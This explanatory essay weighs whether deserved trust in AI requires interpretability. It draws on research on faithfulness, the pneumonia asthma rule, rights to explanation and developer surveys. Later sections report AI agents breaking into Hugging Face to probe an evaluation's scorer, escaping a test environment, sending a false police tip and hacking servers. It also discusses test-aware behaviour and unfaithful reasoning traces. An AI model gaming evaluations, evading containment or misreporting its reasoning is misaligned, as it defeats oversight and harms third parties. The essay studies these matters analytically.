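# Whether interpretability is needed for user trust in AI systems

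## What interpretability, explanation and trust mean

Interpretability is the degree to which people can correctly identify what inside an AI system produced its output. The word also refers to research that tries to identify this. Many people treat interpretability as a condition of trust. If a chatbot suggests a drug dose, and neither the patient nor the pharmacist nor the company behind the chatbot can tell where the suggestion came from, acting on it looks risky. Others reply that people trust doctors and aeroplanes every day without knowing the inner workings of either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems, while the inner workings of the models remain poorly understood.

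Part of the dispute comes from vocabulary. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers often called models interpretable without defining the word, and that they meant different things by it. He found "trust" ambiguous too, since it could mean confidence that a model is accurate, feeling at ease with it, or willingness to hand over control.

### What a language model computes

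Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. A language model takes in text and computes how likely each word (or fragment of a word) is to come next. The program picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The model turns the text into long lists of numbers, which pass through many layers of small processing units called "neurons". Each connection between neurons has a strength, called its weight, and the weights determine how each layer combines the numbers from the layer before.

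A training algorithm, not a person, sets a model's weights. It runs the model on enormous amounts of text and, when a prediction is off, adjusts the weights to make the next one a little better. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." One side effect is hallucination, in which a model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. This happens because the model must always guess the next word during training, and a likely word may not be a true one.

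A language model's developers have all its weights and can record every number it computes on the way to an answer, but they lack a translation of those numbers into terms people can understand. In ordinary software, an engineer can usually find the line of code, written by a person, that turned down a loan application. A language model has no such line. It produces each word through billions of computations, which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls "inscrutable to us, the model's developers" in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

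Researchers have some ways to study how a neural network produces its output. The numbers it computes while processing a text are its internal states, or activations. Sometimes a pattern in them corresponds to a concept that people can name, such as Texas, and this pattern is called a feature. Researchers can also change the internal states while the model runs to change what it writes, which is called steering. Anthropic used both methods to study how a model answered a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Dallas being in Texas became active, and then features for Austin being the capital of Texas. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model used the Texas step to reach its answer.

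A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a network's internal states, such as whether a claim in the text is false. A probe shows that the information is in the network but not that the network uses it, and Barez and colleagues urge caution about drawing conclusions from its presence alone.

These interpretability methods do not give a full account of a model's computation on demand. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers recovered only a fraction of a model's computation on a prompt of some tens of words, and they needed a few hours to understand that fraction.

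### Three things that people call interpretability

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can follow them from start to finish. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from American courts, where judges consult scores that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Her alternative is a short list of rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A defendant could check the whole model by hand. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors and whose formula is a trade secret.

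Such a model is easy to follow because it is small, not because it is made of rules. Lipton points out that a long enough rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. No model as small as Rudin's list can do what a large language model does.

Developers of an opaque model can instead produce an explanation after the fact. An explanation is an account, given to a person, of why a system produced an output or why the output is right, and it may be false. It might be a highlighted passage, a paragraph of prose, or a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin distrusts the imitations. If one agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and users cannot tell which cases it gets wrong. Even a near-perfect imitation can give the wrong reason. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the American data, so an imitation could use race to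 predict a score very well and "explain" that a man scored badly because he is black, even though the original formula did not use race.

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internals, is a different activity again, with a different audience. The Dallas experiment is an example of it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) uses "explainability" for explanations aimed at ordinary people, such as a patient who wants to know the reason for a diagnosis, and "interpretability", in its narrower sense, for explanations aimed at theorists. A finding about a network's features may be correct but useless to the patient, who may be fully satisfied by an explanation that has no connection with what the system computed.

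### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces its reader, whether or not it is true of the system. It is faithful if it correctly reports what caused the output. Suppose a colleague arrives an hour late and blames a delayed train. Her explanation is plausible because trains on that line are often delayed. But if she overslept and took a later train that ran on time, her explanation is unfaithful even if the earlier train was delayed, because the delay did not make her late.

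Anthropic's researchers found that when Claude added 36 and 59, one path in the network computed the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked Claude how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add but not the one the network had used. Anthropic guesses that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

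Readers cannot detect an unfaithful explanation just by reading it carefully. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that human judgement measures only plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge takes it for the real basis of a risk score. They also expect no explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, since it has to leave something out, so they would rather ask how faithful it is. Researchers have to measure this with indirect tests that rest on different assumptions. As a result, the conclusions can vary with the task and the model, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

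The explanation that chatbot users now see most often is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before its final answer. Developers introduced these intermediate steps because they improve performance, particularly in mathematics, coding and science. The model generates the trace word by word like any other text, so researchers have to test whether it reflects what produced the answer, even though it looks like the working a student shows in an exam. Many products replace the trace with a reasoning summary, a shortened rewriting that can leave out a step or tidy up a messy one. Even a summary that is faithful to the trace can be wrong about how the model reached its answer if the trace is wrong.

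### Trust, reliance and deserved trust

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when a mistake would harm them. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that trust exists only where the user perceives risk, so an experiment that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust.

Reliance is something a person does. A driver trusts a mechanic if she is willing to let him repair her brakes, and she relies on him when she leaves the car and later drives it home without a second opinion. She may rely on him despite her doubts if his is the only garage in town. Her trust is deserved if it matches how reliable he is for the task. Being good at repairing brakes does not make him a good tax adviser. Ding, Facciani and colleagues use this example in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* to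 make the same point about AI.

Their experiment shows how easily reported trust can rise for a poor reason. They had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Ratings were higher when an answer came with citations, even when the researchers had picked the links at random from those for other people's questions. Relevant links raised ratings further. A random link is no evidence that an answer is right, so the extra trust from random links was undeserved. Participants checked links for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, although 83 of the 197 people who were shown links checked at least one.

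Jacovi and colleagues set a stricter standard, warranted trust, which requires that trust result from the system's reliability as well as match it. A user who trusts an accurate system because its interface looks polished does not meet this standard, even if the system never fails them. The researchers propose testing for warranted trust by measuring trust, making the system worse or better, and measuring trust again. If trust does not change, it was based on something other than reliability.

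### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Jacovi and colleagues also describe how a good explanation could help a user. A model might answer yes-or-no questions correctly only half the time, no better than a coin toss. If an explanation reveals that the model is mostly right about one group of cases and mostly wrong about another, the user knows when to rely on it, even though its accuracy has not changed.

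Discrimination measures how well a person tells a system's right answers from its wrong ones. It is the share of right answers the person accepts minus the share of wrong answers they accept. Accepting wrong answers is called overreliance. In an invented example, an AI gives 50 right and 50 wrong answers. Without explanations, a user accepts 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations, the user accepts 80% and 60% respectively. Discrimination is 20 percentage points in both cases, and the user correctly accepts or rejects 60 of the 100 answers each time.

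| | 50 right, no explanations | 50 right, explanations | 70 right, no explanations | 70 right, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers the user accepts | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 42 of 70 | 56 of 70 |
| Wrong answers the user accepts | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 12 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| All answers the user accepts | 50 | 70 | 54 | 74 |
| Discrimination | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
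| Correct judgements out of 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 68 |

With the AI that is right half the time, explanations raise acceptance from 50 answers to 70. Ten of the 20 extra answers are right and ten are wrong, so discrimination stays at 20 points and the user still judges 60 answers correctly. An experimenter who measured only acceptance would report that explanations build trust.

The right-hand half of the table is easier to misread. The AI is now right 70 times in 100 and the user behaves exactly as in the left-hand half, yet correct judgements rise from 60 to 68. The rise comes from the user accepting more answers from an AI that is usually right, not from better judgement. Accepting all 100 answers unread would have given 70 correct judgements.

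If the AI is right a share *p* of the time, and the user accepts a share *a* of its right answers and *b* of its wrong ones, the share of correct judgements is *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*). Discrimination is *a* − *b*. If explanations raise *a* and *b* by the same amount *d*, discrimination stays the same and the share of correct judgements changes by *d*(2*p* − 1). When *d* is 0.2, that means no change at *p* = 0.5, a gain of 8 correct judgements in 100 at *p* = 0.7, and a loss of 8 in 100 at *p* = 0.3.

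An explanation can help users tell right answers from wrong ones without being faithful to how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains itself by highlighting random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to accept the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and would do better at their task, even though the highlights don't show how the system works.

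### Three questions in one

"Is interpretability needed for user trust?" can be a question about whether people will, in practice, trust and rely on a system that nobody can see into. Surveys, usage figures and experiments can help answer this, although people who say they want explanations may keep using a system that gives them none.

Whether users need interpretability to trust an AI system can also be a question about whether their trust is deserved. In a comparison from Jacovi and colleagues, a patient may have good reason to trust a doctor who cites respectable studies for her advice, or one with a long record of correct diagnoses. Only the first doctor shows the patient any reasoning. The dispute is over whether, and when, a track record can also justify trust in an AI system.

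The question may also be about experts who act for users. Most people will never look at a feature or a probe, but specialists can, and Jacovi and colleagues count an expert's opinion as one way for a non-expert to gain well-founded trust, "by proxy". Specialists already do some of this in work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and checking that it does. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some developers of the most advanced models have begun to supplement their alignment evaluations with interpretability techniques. The user then has to decide whether to believe the experts, which is a matter of trust between people.

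## Arguments over whether deserved trust requires interpretability

Philosophers, computer scientists and doctors disagree about whether people can know that an AI system deserves trust without knowing how it reaches its answers. Those who think this is impossible usually have high-stakes decisions in mind, such as bail, medical treatment or the loss of a job. Their opponents point out that people already depend on drugs, colleagues and institutions whose inner workings they cannot examine.

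### Rudin's argument for models that people can follow

Rudin argues against explaining black boxes, which she defines as models that are too complicated to follow or that their owners keep secret. An explanation that matched such a model in every case could replace it, so an explanation of a model worth keeping must differ from it in some cases. Users cannot tell which cases those are, and a wrong explanation of a bail decision or a diagnosis can do serious harm. Rudin adds that for most such decisions developers can build an interpretable model that is just as accurate, and concludes that they should do so instead.

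The argument depends mostly on Rudin's claim that simple methods often predict about as accurately as complex ones. She makes this claim chiefly for data that come as a table of meaningful facts, such as age and number of arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Her team gained more from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a black box, though she allowed that some might exist.

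Readable models also have practical advantages. A judge who sees a COMPAS score may not know that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and so may not allow for it. Readable models that use few inputs also leave less room for typing errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in 130 entries, compared with about 3% for the three facts in Rudin's rule list.

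Rudin writes that because some explanations are wrong, people cannot trust the explanations, and so cannot trust the model. The last step does not hold, because a wrong explanation does not make a model's answers less accurate. Claude correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95, even though it gave a false account of how it did so. Approximate explanations may also be useful. According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, they can help clinicians understand how a system behaves and make the clinician and the system more accurate together.

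The argument also covers fewer cases than it seems to. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally good readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) has a stricter version, which requires the deployer to prove that no readable model of similar accuracy exists. Under either rule, a court could not use a chatbot to predict arrests if a short list of rules predicts them as well. But for the rest of a chatbot's work, no equally good readable model exists, so the milder rule forbids nothing and the stricter one requires a company to prove that none exists.

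### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived. On one dataset the networks scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted facts about a patient.

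The team had also trained a system that learns readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the care worked. At home they would have been in much more danger.

The researchers inferred that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, but they rejected the networks because they could not find out what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women had also received prompt treatment, the networks' predictions might have led doctors to send them home. The researchers used logistic regression instead, where they could correct the asthma weight by hand.

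Caruana and colleagues later showed that choosing an interpretable model need not reduce accuracy much. They trained a model on data from 14,199 patients in the same project. It adds up 56 contributions, each of which a doctor can view as a graph or heat map. The model scored 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression. It also learned the asthma pattern, but a doctor could delete that graph. It associated chest pain and chronic lung disease with lower risk too, probably for the same reason.

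The argument from this case is that models learn patterns that are dangerous to act on, and that a high score on test patients will not reveal them, because those patients received the same care as the patients in the training data. People can only remove the patterns they can find, so on this argument a model must be interpretable where its bad advice can kill.

Critics answer that the model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, but that the developers wanted to know something else. Caruana (2022) grants part of this in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, saying that the same model is good for health insurers but needs repair before it guides treatment. The critics would test a system on the exact decision it will inform and forbid other uses.

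That remedy is hard to apply here. A direct test would mean sending asthmatic patients home and counting the deaths, and Caruana and colleagues note that changing patients' care to get better data is usually unethical. Someone also has to suspect a problem before testing for it. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the doctors worked out the likely cause after the researchers showed them the rule.

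Still, the warning in the pneumonia case came from a readable but less accurate model of the same data, and nobody ever interpreted the neural networks themselves. A hospital could likewise use a readable model to find misleading patterns in its records, correct them, and then deploy an opaque model. The only misleading patterns left would be those that an opaque model learns and a readable one does not, and the pneumonia case does not show how common those are.

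### Reasons that let people contest a decision

After 2009 the schools of Washington, D.C. used a scoring model called IMPACT to identify poor teachers. Some teachers lost their jobs and could find nobody to explain why. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh uses this case to argue that institutions such as employers, courts, lenders and welfare offices owe people explanations. These institutions decide important things about people who cannot realistically avoid them, so they are fair and legitimate only if those people can have a say in the rules, adapt to them and get mistakes corrected. People cannot do any of this without knowing the rules and the reasons for them. Giving reasons is also a manageable burden, since many legal systems already require it.

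Evidence of a mistake may not be enough if people cannot interpret it. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill jobs and got none of them. After he learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test, his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh thinks that without such help, most applicants would not have understood the same evidence, because they would not have known why employers thought the test was relevant.

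The explanations she asks for are fairly simple. The Australian government used an algorithm to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, so people with seasonal work got demands for money they did not owe. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could show that their demands were wrong without any details of how the algorithm had handled their case.

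A neural network may have no such rule to publicise. Vredenburgh suggests that developers use simpler models to state the rules approximately, but Rudin's objection applies here too, since the approximate rule may not be the one the system applied. Vredenburgh agrees that false explanations are useless or harmful, and what she requires depends on the stakes. If a system hands out punishments or withholds things people are entitled to, she would rule out opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to comply. If it distributes benefits such as jobs, rougher explanations may be enough. *No right to an explanation* disputes even this much, arguing that in most cases there is no such right.

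Her argument is based on fairness, so people would have a claim to know the rules even if the system never made a mistake. It applies only to institutions that people cannot avoid. It would cover a chatbot used by a benefits office, but not the same chatbot when someone chooses to use it for recipes.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Opponents of an interpretability requirement compare diagnostic systems to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have given lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although the reason it works is still uncertain. On this view, it is reasonable to take a drug if there is good evidence that it works, and trials can supply that evidence without explaining the mechanism. The same should apply to diagnostic systems. If an opaque system is more accurate than an interpretable one,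 insisting on the interpretable one means missing diseases that the opaque one would have caught.

Medical history also shows that a convincing explanation can mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return. Trials showed this theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because those people developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group.

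I think this argument shows that people can have good reason to depend on something they do not understand, but it offers little reassurance to users of a general chatbot. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule that researchers tested, and regulators approve drugs for particular conditions, whereas developers keep replacing chatbots with new versions and people ask them about anything. Defenders of the argument accept the full parallel with drugs. They want medical AI systems to go through trials against usual care, and they would limit each system to the tasks it has passed. A program that looks for one eye disease could meet that standard, but no company can run a trial for every question people ask a chatbot.

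### Belief that rests on a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base the medical argument on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can describe the process. People know the temperature from a thermometer without knowing how it works. Durán and Jongsma call their version for computer systems "computational reliabilism". If a system's tests, its history and expert judgement all indicate that it is usually right, a doctor is justified in believing its output. They also doubt that transparency alone would be enough. According to *Transparent AI* (2021), they hold that current methods, such as adding a readable model that imitates the opaque one, cannot fully remove the opacity.

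Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that being justified in believing something is different from being justified in acting on it. If a reliable system predicts that a patient has six months to live, the doctor may be justified in believing it, but whether to offer another round of chemotherapy depends on what the patient wants from those months. Durán and Jongsma agree that reliable results do not settle what a doctor should do. The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest, and they differ mainly over how much reason there still is to fear black-box algorithms.

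Another difficulty is that a process is reliable only for some range of cases. A system that is right about 95% of patients may be wrong about most patients over 90. A doctor who wants to know about one patient must therefore decide which group's record to go by.

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of trust. "Intrinsic" trust comes from seeing that a system's reasoning matches one's own idea of good reasoning. "Extrinsic" trust comes from evidence about results, such as test scores, a record of use or the word of an expert. Intrinsic trust goes wrong if the explanation misrepresents the system's reasoning, or if one's own idea of good reasoning is mistaken, as it was for the surgeons who removed too much tissue. Extrinsic trust goes wrong if the evaluation does not resemble later cases.

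### Where track records fail

Rare failures may not show up in a system's record. If a system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it handles *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, which statisticians use as an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence. So 3,000 cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of one in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above one in a million, at the same confidence, takes about three million cases without a failure.

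High average accuracy can also hide errors on a small group of patients. The pneumonia researchers tested their models on 4,352 patients. If one patient in 200 had some unusual condition, the test would include about 22 of them. A model that was wrong about all 22 would lose only half a percentage point of accuracy.

A track record can also go out of date when conditions change. Rudin describes a neural network for chest x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of x-ray machine and nothing about the patient's lungs. Such a system can do well until the hospital buys new equipment. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed predictions from the company BreezoMeter that rated the air quality as good, while other models rated it as dangerous and people found ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out what went wrong because the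 model is proprietary.

Interpretability would have helped with the x-rays, since anyone who saw the network relying on that word would have been alarmed. A test at a second hospital with different machines would also have helped. For rare cases and changed conditions, the alternatives to looking inside a system are testing it more and watching it in use, and which is better probably depends on the cost.

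Passing tests may not justify trust in a system that behaves differently when tested. In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and to turn the pollution controls fully on only then. A car with this software was as likely to pass as one without it, so passing the test, however many times, was no evidence that a car lacked the software.

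A language model might do something similar without anyone having programmed it to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (language models that act on their own, for instance by running code) broke into the AI hosting platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (August 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. The incident shows that a system can work on the scoring as well as on the task, in which case the score is less informative than it appears, but it does not show whether the agents would have behaved better or worse outside a test.

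If a system can tell when it is being tested, evaluators could disguise the test or watch the system in ordinary use. They could also examine its internal states, where interpretability has the most to add because its evidence does not depend on the system's behaviour alone. The possibility of test-aware systems does not establish whether current methods are good enough to provide that evidence.

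### Other ways to the same ends

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, objects that people usually want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that there are other ways to achieve them. Krishnan argues that it would be better to pursue those ends directly, since the term "interpretability" has no agreed meaning.

Discrimination is the clearest example of a problem that people can notice without looking inside a procedure. American regulators treat it as a warning sign if a hiring procedure selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. If an employer hires 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, and the employer may have to explain the gap.

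Krishnan's argument works well for aims that people can state and measure in advance, but the pneumonia team could not list everything that might be wrong. They could have tested for an asthma effect, but they knew to look for one only because the rules were readable. An auditor checking for known dangers can do without interpretability more easily than one looking for unknown dangers.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that we hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than we hold people. Nobody can inspect a judge's brain, and the reasons people give for their decisions are often incomplete or made up afterwards, yet we accept them. They argue that it is therefore unreasonable to ask more of an algorithm than the kind of reasons people give each other.

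*On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) uses "Humphreys opacity" for situations in which the person responsible cannot follow, in time, the steps from an input to an output. Language models are opaque in this sense to both users and engineers. Bureaucracies are opaque in the same way, but governments have spent centuries learning to manage this opacity with specialists, audits and records.

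The comparison is fair, but it can also support asking more of people. The right to an explanation that Vredenburgh defends applies to human officials as well as machines. There are also reasons to treat people and machines differently. A judge's colleagues know from experience how people go wrong, and a higher court can question her reasoning and overturn it. If she has an odd prejudice, it affects the cases in her courtroom, while a fault in a widely used model affects everyone who uses it. Schliesser adds that organisations that adopt language models will remove steps that people could follow, including steps in the procedures for managing opacity. An office may therefore become harder to check even if the model is no more opaque than the clerk it replaces.

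### Holding someone to account

The Hugging Face break-in is one of several incidents that have brought accountability into the dispute. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026), an article written with Cullen O'Keefe for the legal website Lawfare, mentions others. Agents built by Anthropic sent a police force a false tip and used security flaws to run commands on other people's servers. Google's Gemini escaped from an outside firm's test environment and broke into several companies. Winter and O'Keefe argue that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not give up the ability to scrutinise their systems in order to make them more capable.

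That conclusion follows if accountability requires knowing why a system acted as well as what it did, and if nobody can find out why without some view of its reasoning. Why someone acted often matters in law. For example, criminal courts treat a deliberate killing differently from an accident. METR examined the agents' reasoning as well as their behaviour before it said what the attack seemed to be for. A list of the commands they ran might not have been enough to show its purpose.

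Some forms of accountability do not require knowing why a system acted as it did. In many countries the maker of a defective product has to compensate people it injures even if nobody was careless. Courts could treat AI agents the same way, so that people harmed by an agent would be compensated even if nobody could explain its behavior. Other forms of accountability require an explanation, which compensation does not provide. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues, according to MINT's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, that the public must be able to know how those who govern use their power and to challenge that use, which opaque systems may make impossible.

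Monitoring often falls short of interpretability. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe reading a model's reasoning trace and stepping in if it shows a worrying intention. This is much easier than interpreting a network's internal states, but it depends on the trace being faithful to the model's actual reasoning. If it is not, an investigator may find a motive in the text that had little to do with what the agent did. The company could still pay for the damage, but it would not know what to fix before running the agent again.

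## Trust in opaque systems in surveys, everyday use and law

Very large numbers of people use chatbots even though nobody can fully explain how the models produce their answers. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, gives the company's number of weekly users as 1.2 billion. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the same number for ChatGPT, so both reports rely on the company's own count. According to CTV News, OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February, so the number grew by about a third in seven months if both figures count the same thing. During those months OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and got past the restrictions on them in several other incidents. Use still grew after the news, although it might have grown faster without it.

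These figures show that people will use an opaque system, but not that they trust it. OpenAI links use to trust, saying that "as people gain confidence in the technology, they use it more deeply". But people also use ChatGPT because it is quick, because their employer expects it, or because a mistake would not matter. Someone who asks for a birthday poem takes no risk, so does not need to trust the chatbot.

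People's uses of chatbots are more informative about trust than the number of users. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of American adults surveyed from 17 to 23 February used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. About four in ten used them to search for information, and 38% of those with jobs used them for tasks at work. A quarter or less used them for medical advice, and 13% used them for news. These differences may reflect what people need as much as what they trust, since a quarter or less also used chatbots for fun or to make images, where mistakes are less serious.

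The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a survey of 5,119 people in which 40% expected AI to make society worse, 67% distrusted the government to regulate it, and 59% distrusted companies. These figures don't measure whether people trust a chatbot's answers, since people can distrust an oil company and still expect its petrol to work in their car.

### Use and distrust rising together

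*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, is the largest international survey on the subject. It surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 66% intentionally used AI on a regular basis, while 46% were willing to trust AI systems, according to the Rwandan newspaper The New Times. At least 20% of respondents therefore used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

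About half of respondents said they did not feel they understood AI, or when and how it is used, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*. Combined with the share who used AI regularly, this means that at least 16% used it regularly without feeling that they understood it. The New Times reports that 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and that 56% made mistakes in their work because of AI. Some respondents may have had different systems in mind for different questions, such as a chatbot when they said they used AI and a self-driving car when they said they would not trust it.

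Software developers are a useful comparison because they use AI heavily and can often tell when it is wrong. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports results from the programming question-and-answer site's yearly survey. The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, the share with a favourable view of the tools fell from 72.0% to 59.7%, and the share with an unfavourable view rose from 6.4% to 20.4%. Among people learning to program, use rose from 63.0% to 73.3% while favourable views fell from 72.2% to 52.8%.

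In the same 2025 survey, with over 49,000 responses, 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, according to the trade publication ADTmag (2026). Only 3% trusted it highly. A Stack Overflow summary put trust at 29%, down from 40%, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

Use and distrust can rise together. Developers who adopt a tool late may be more sceptical than those who adopted it early, so the average opinion of users can fall without anyone changing their mind. Employers may also push people to use tools they dislike, and people see more mistakes as they use a tool more. ADTmag describes developers' main complaint as output that is "almost right", meaning that it looks plausible and runs but still wastes time. They would object to such errors even if they understood perfectly how the tool worked.

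### Trust on condition of checking

In 2026 Stack Overflow changed the possible answers to its trust question. It asked how far people trusted what AI tools and agents produced for them at work, and 14,304 people answered. The full survey had 30,903 responses from 169 countries, and ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026) dates it to June to August. Stack Overflow (2026) gives these results:

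| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow reports that 87% of developers in its 2026 survey trust AI output to some degree, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The comparison is misleading because the 87% is the total for four answers expressing some trust, which the 2025 survey did not offer. A developer who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks counts as trusting it in 2026, but might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. Favourable views, which Stack Overflow measured similarly in both years, rose only from about 60% to 62%.

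The most common answer in 2026 was that trust depends on being able to check the output. A developer can check code by running tests, without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. The result is some evidence that people who work with AI every day care more about verification than about interpretability. But none of the six answer options was about understanding how a tool works, so respondents who wanted that had no way to say so.

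The survey also asked how important it is for an AI tool to cite its sources. Of 13,945 people, 52.1% said it was very important, 26.5% said important and 14.0% said somewhat important. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) combines these figures into a claim that trusting AI's answers "requires source attribution (93%)". This overstates the result, since people can think citations are somewhat important without requiring them. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the result, as it sells its archive of answers to AI developers. Citations help readers check a claim but don't show how the model arrived at it.

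Developers may not do the checking that they say their trust depends on. ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* describes a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-review tools. The survey found that 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet fewer than half said they reviewed it before adding it to a project. Effort may be one reason, since 38% said reviewing AI code takes more work than reviewing a colleague's. The 96% figure is less striking than it sounds, because a developer who expects one error in 1,000 lines also does not fully trust the code. But if the survey is right, many developers who doubt the code use it without checking it.

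Both developer surveys have weak samples. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that Stack Overflow's respondents choose to take part and may not represent developers worldwide. People who have given up on AI or Stack Overflow are probably less likely to answer.

A more basic problem is that these surveys covered only opaque systems. Showing that opacity reduces trust would require comparing people's attitudes to opaque systems with their attitudes to similar systems they could understand, which none of the surveys did.

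### Interpretability against accuracy

For *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Nussberger, Luo and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 participants, none of them chosen for expertise in AI. Participants considered real uses of AI and rated how important it was for the system's decisions to be interpretable. They valued interpretability whether the AI made the decision or only recommended one, and whether it was more or less accurate. They valued it more when the stakes were high and when the AI was distributing something scarce.

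The researchers then asked participants to choose between accuracy and interpretability by describing systems that were more accurate but harder to interpret. Participants put accuracy first when stakes were high and resources scarce, the same conditions that had made them value interpretability most. People seem to want both, but to give up interpretability when it would lead to fewer correct decisions. Rudin concludes the opposite, that interpretable models matter most in high-stakes decisions, although she would reject the choice itself, since she thinks a readable model can usually match an opaque one in accuracy.

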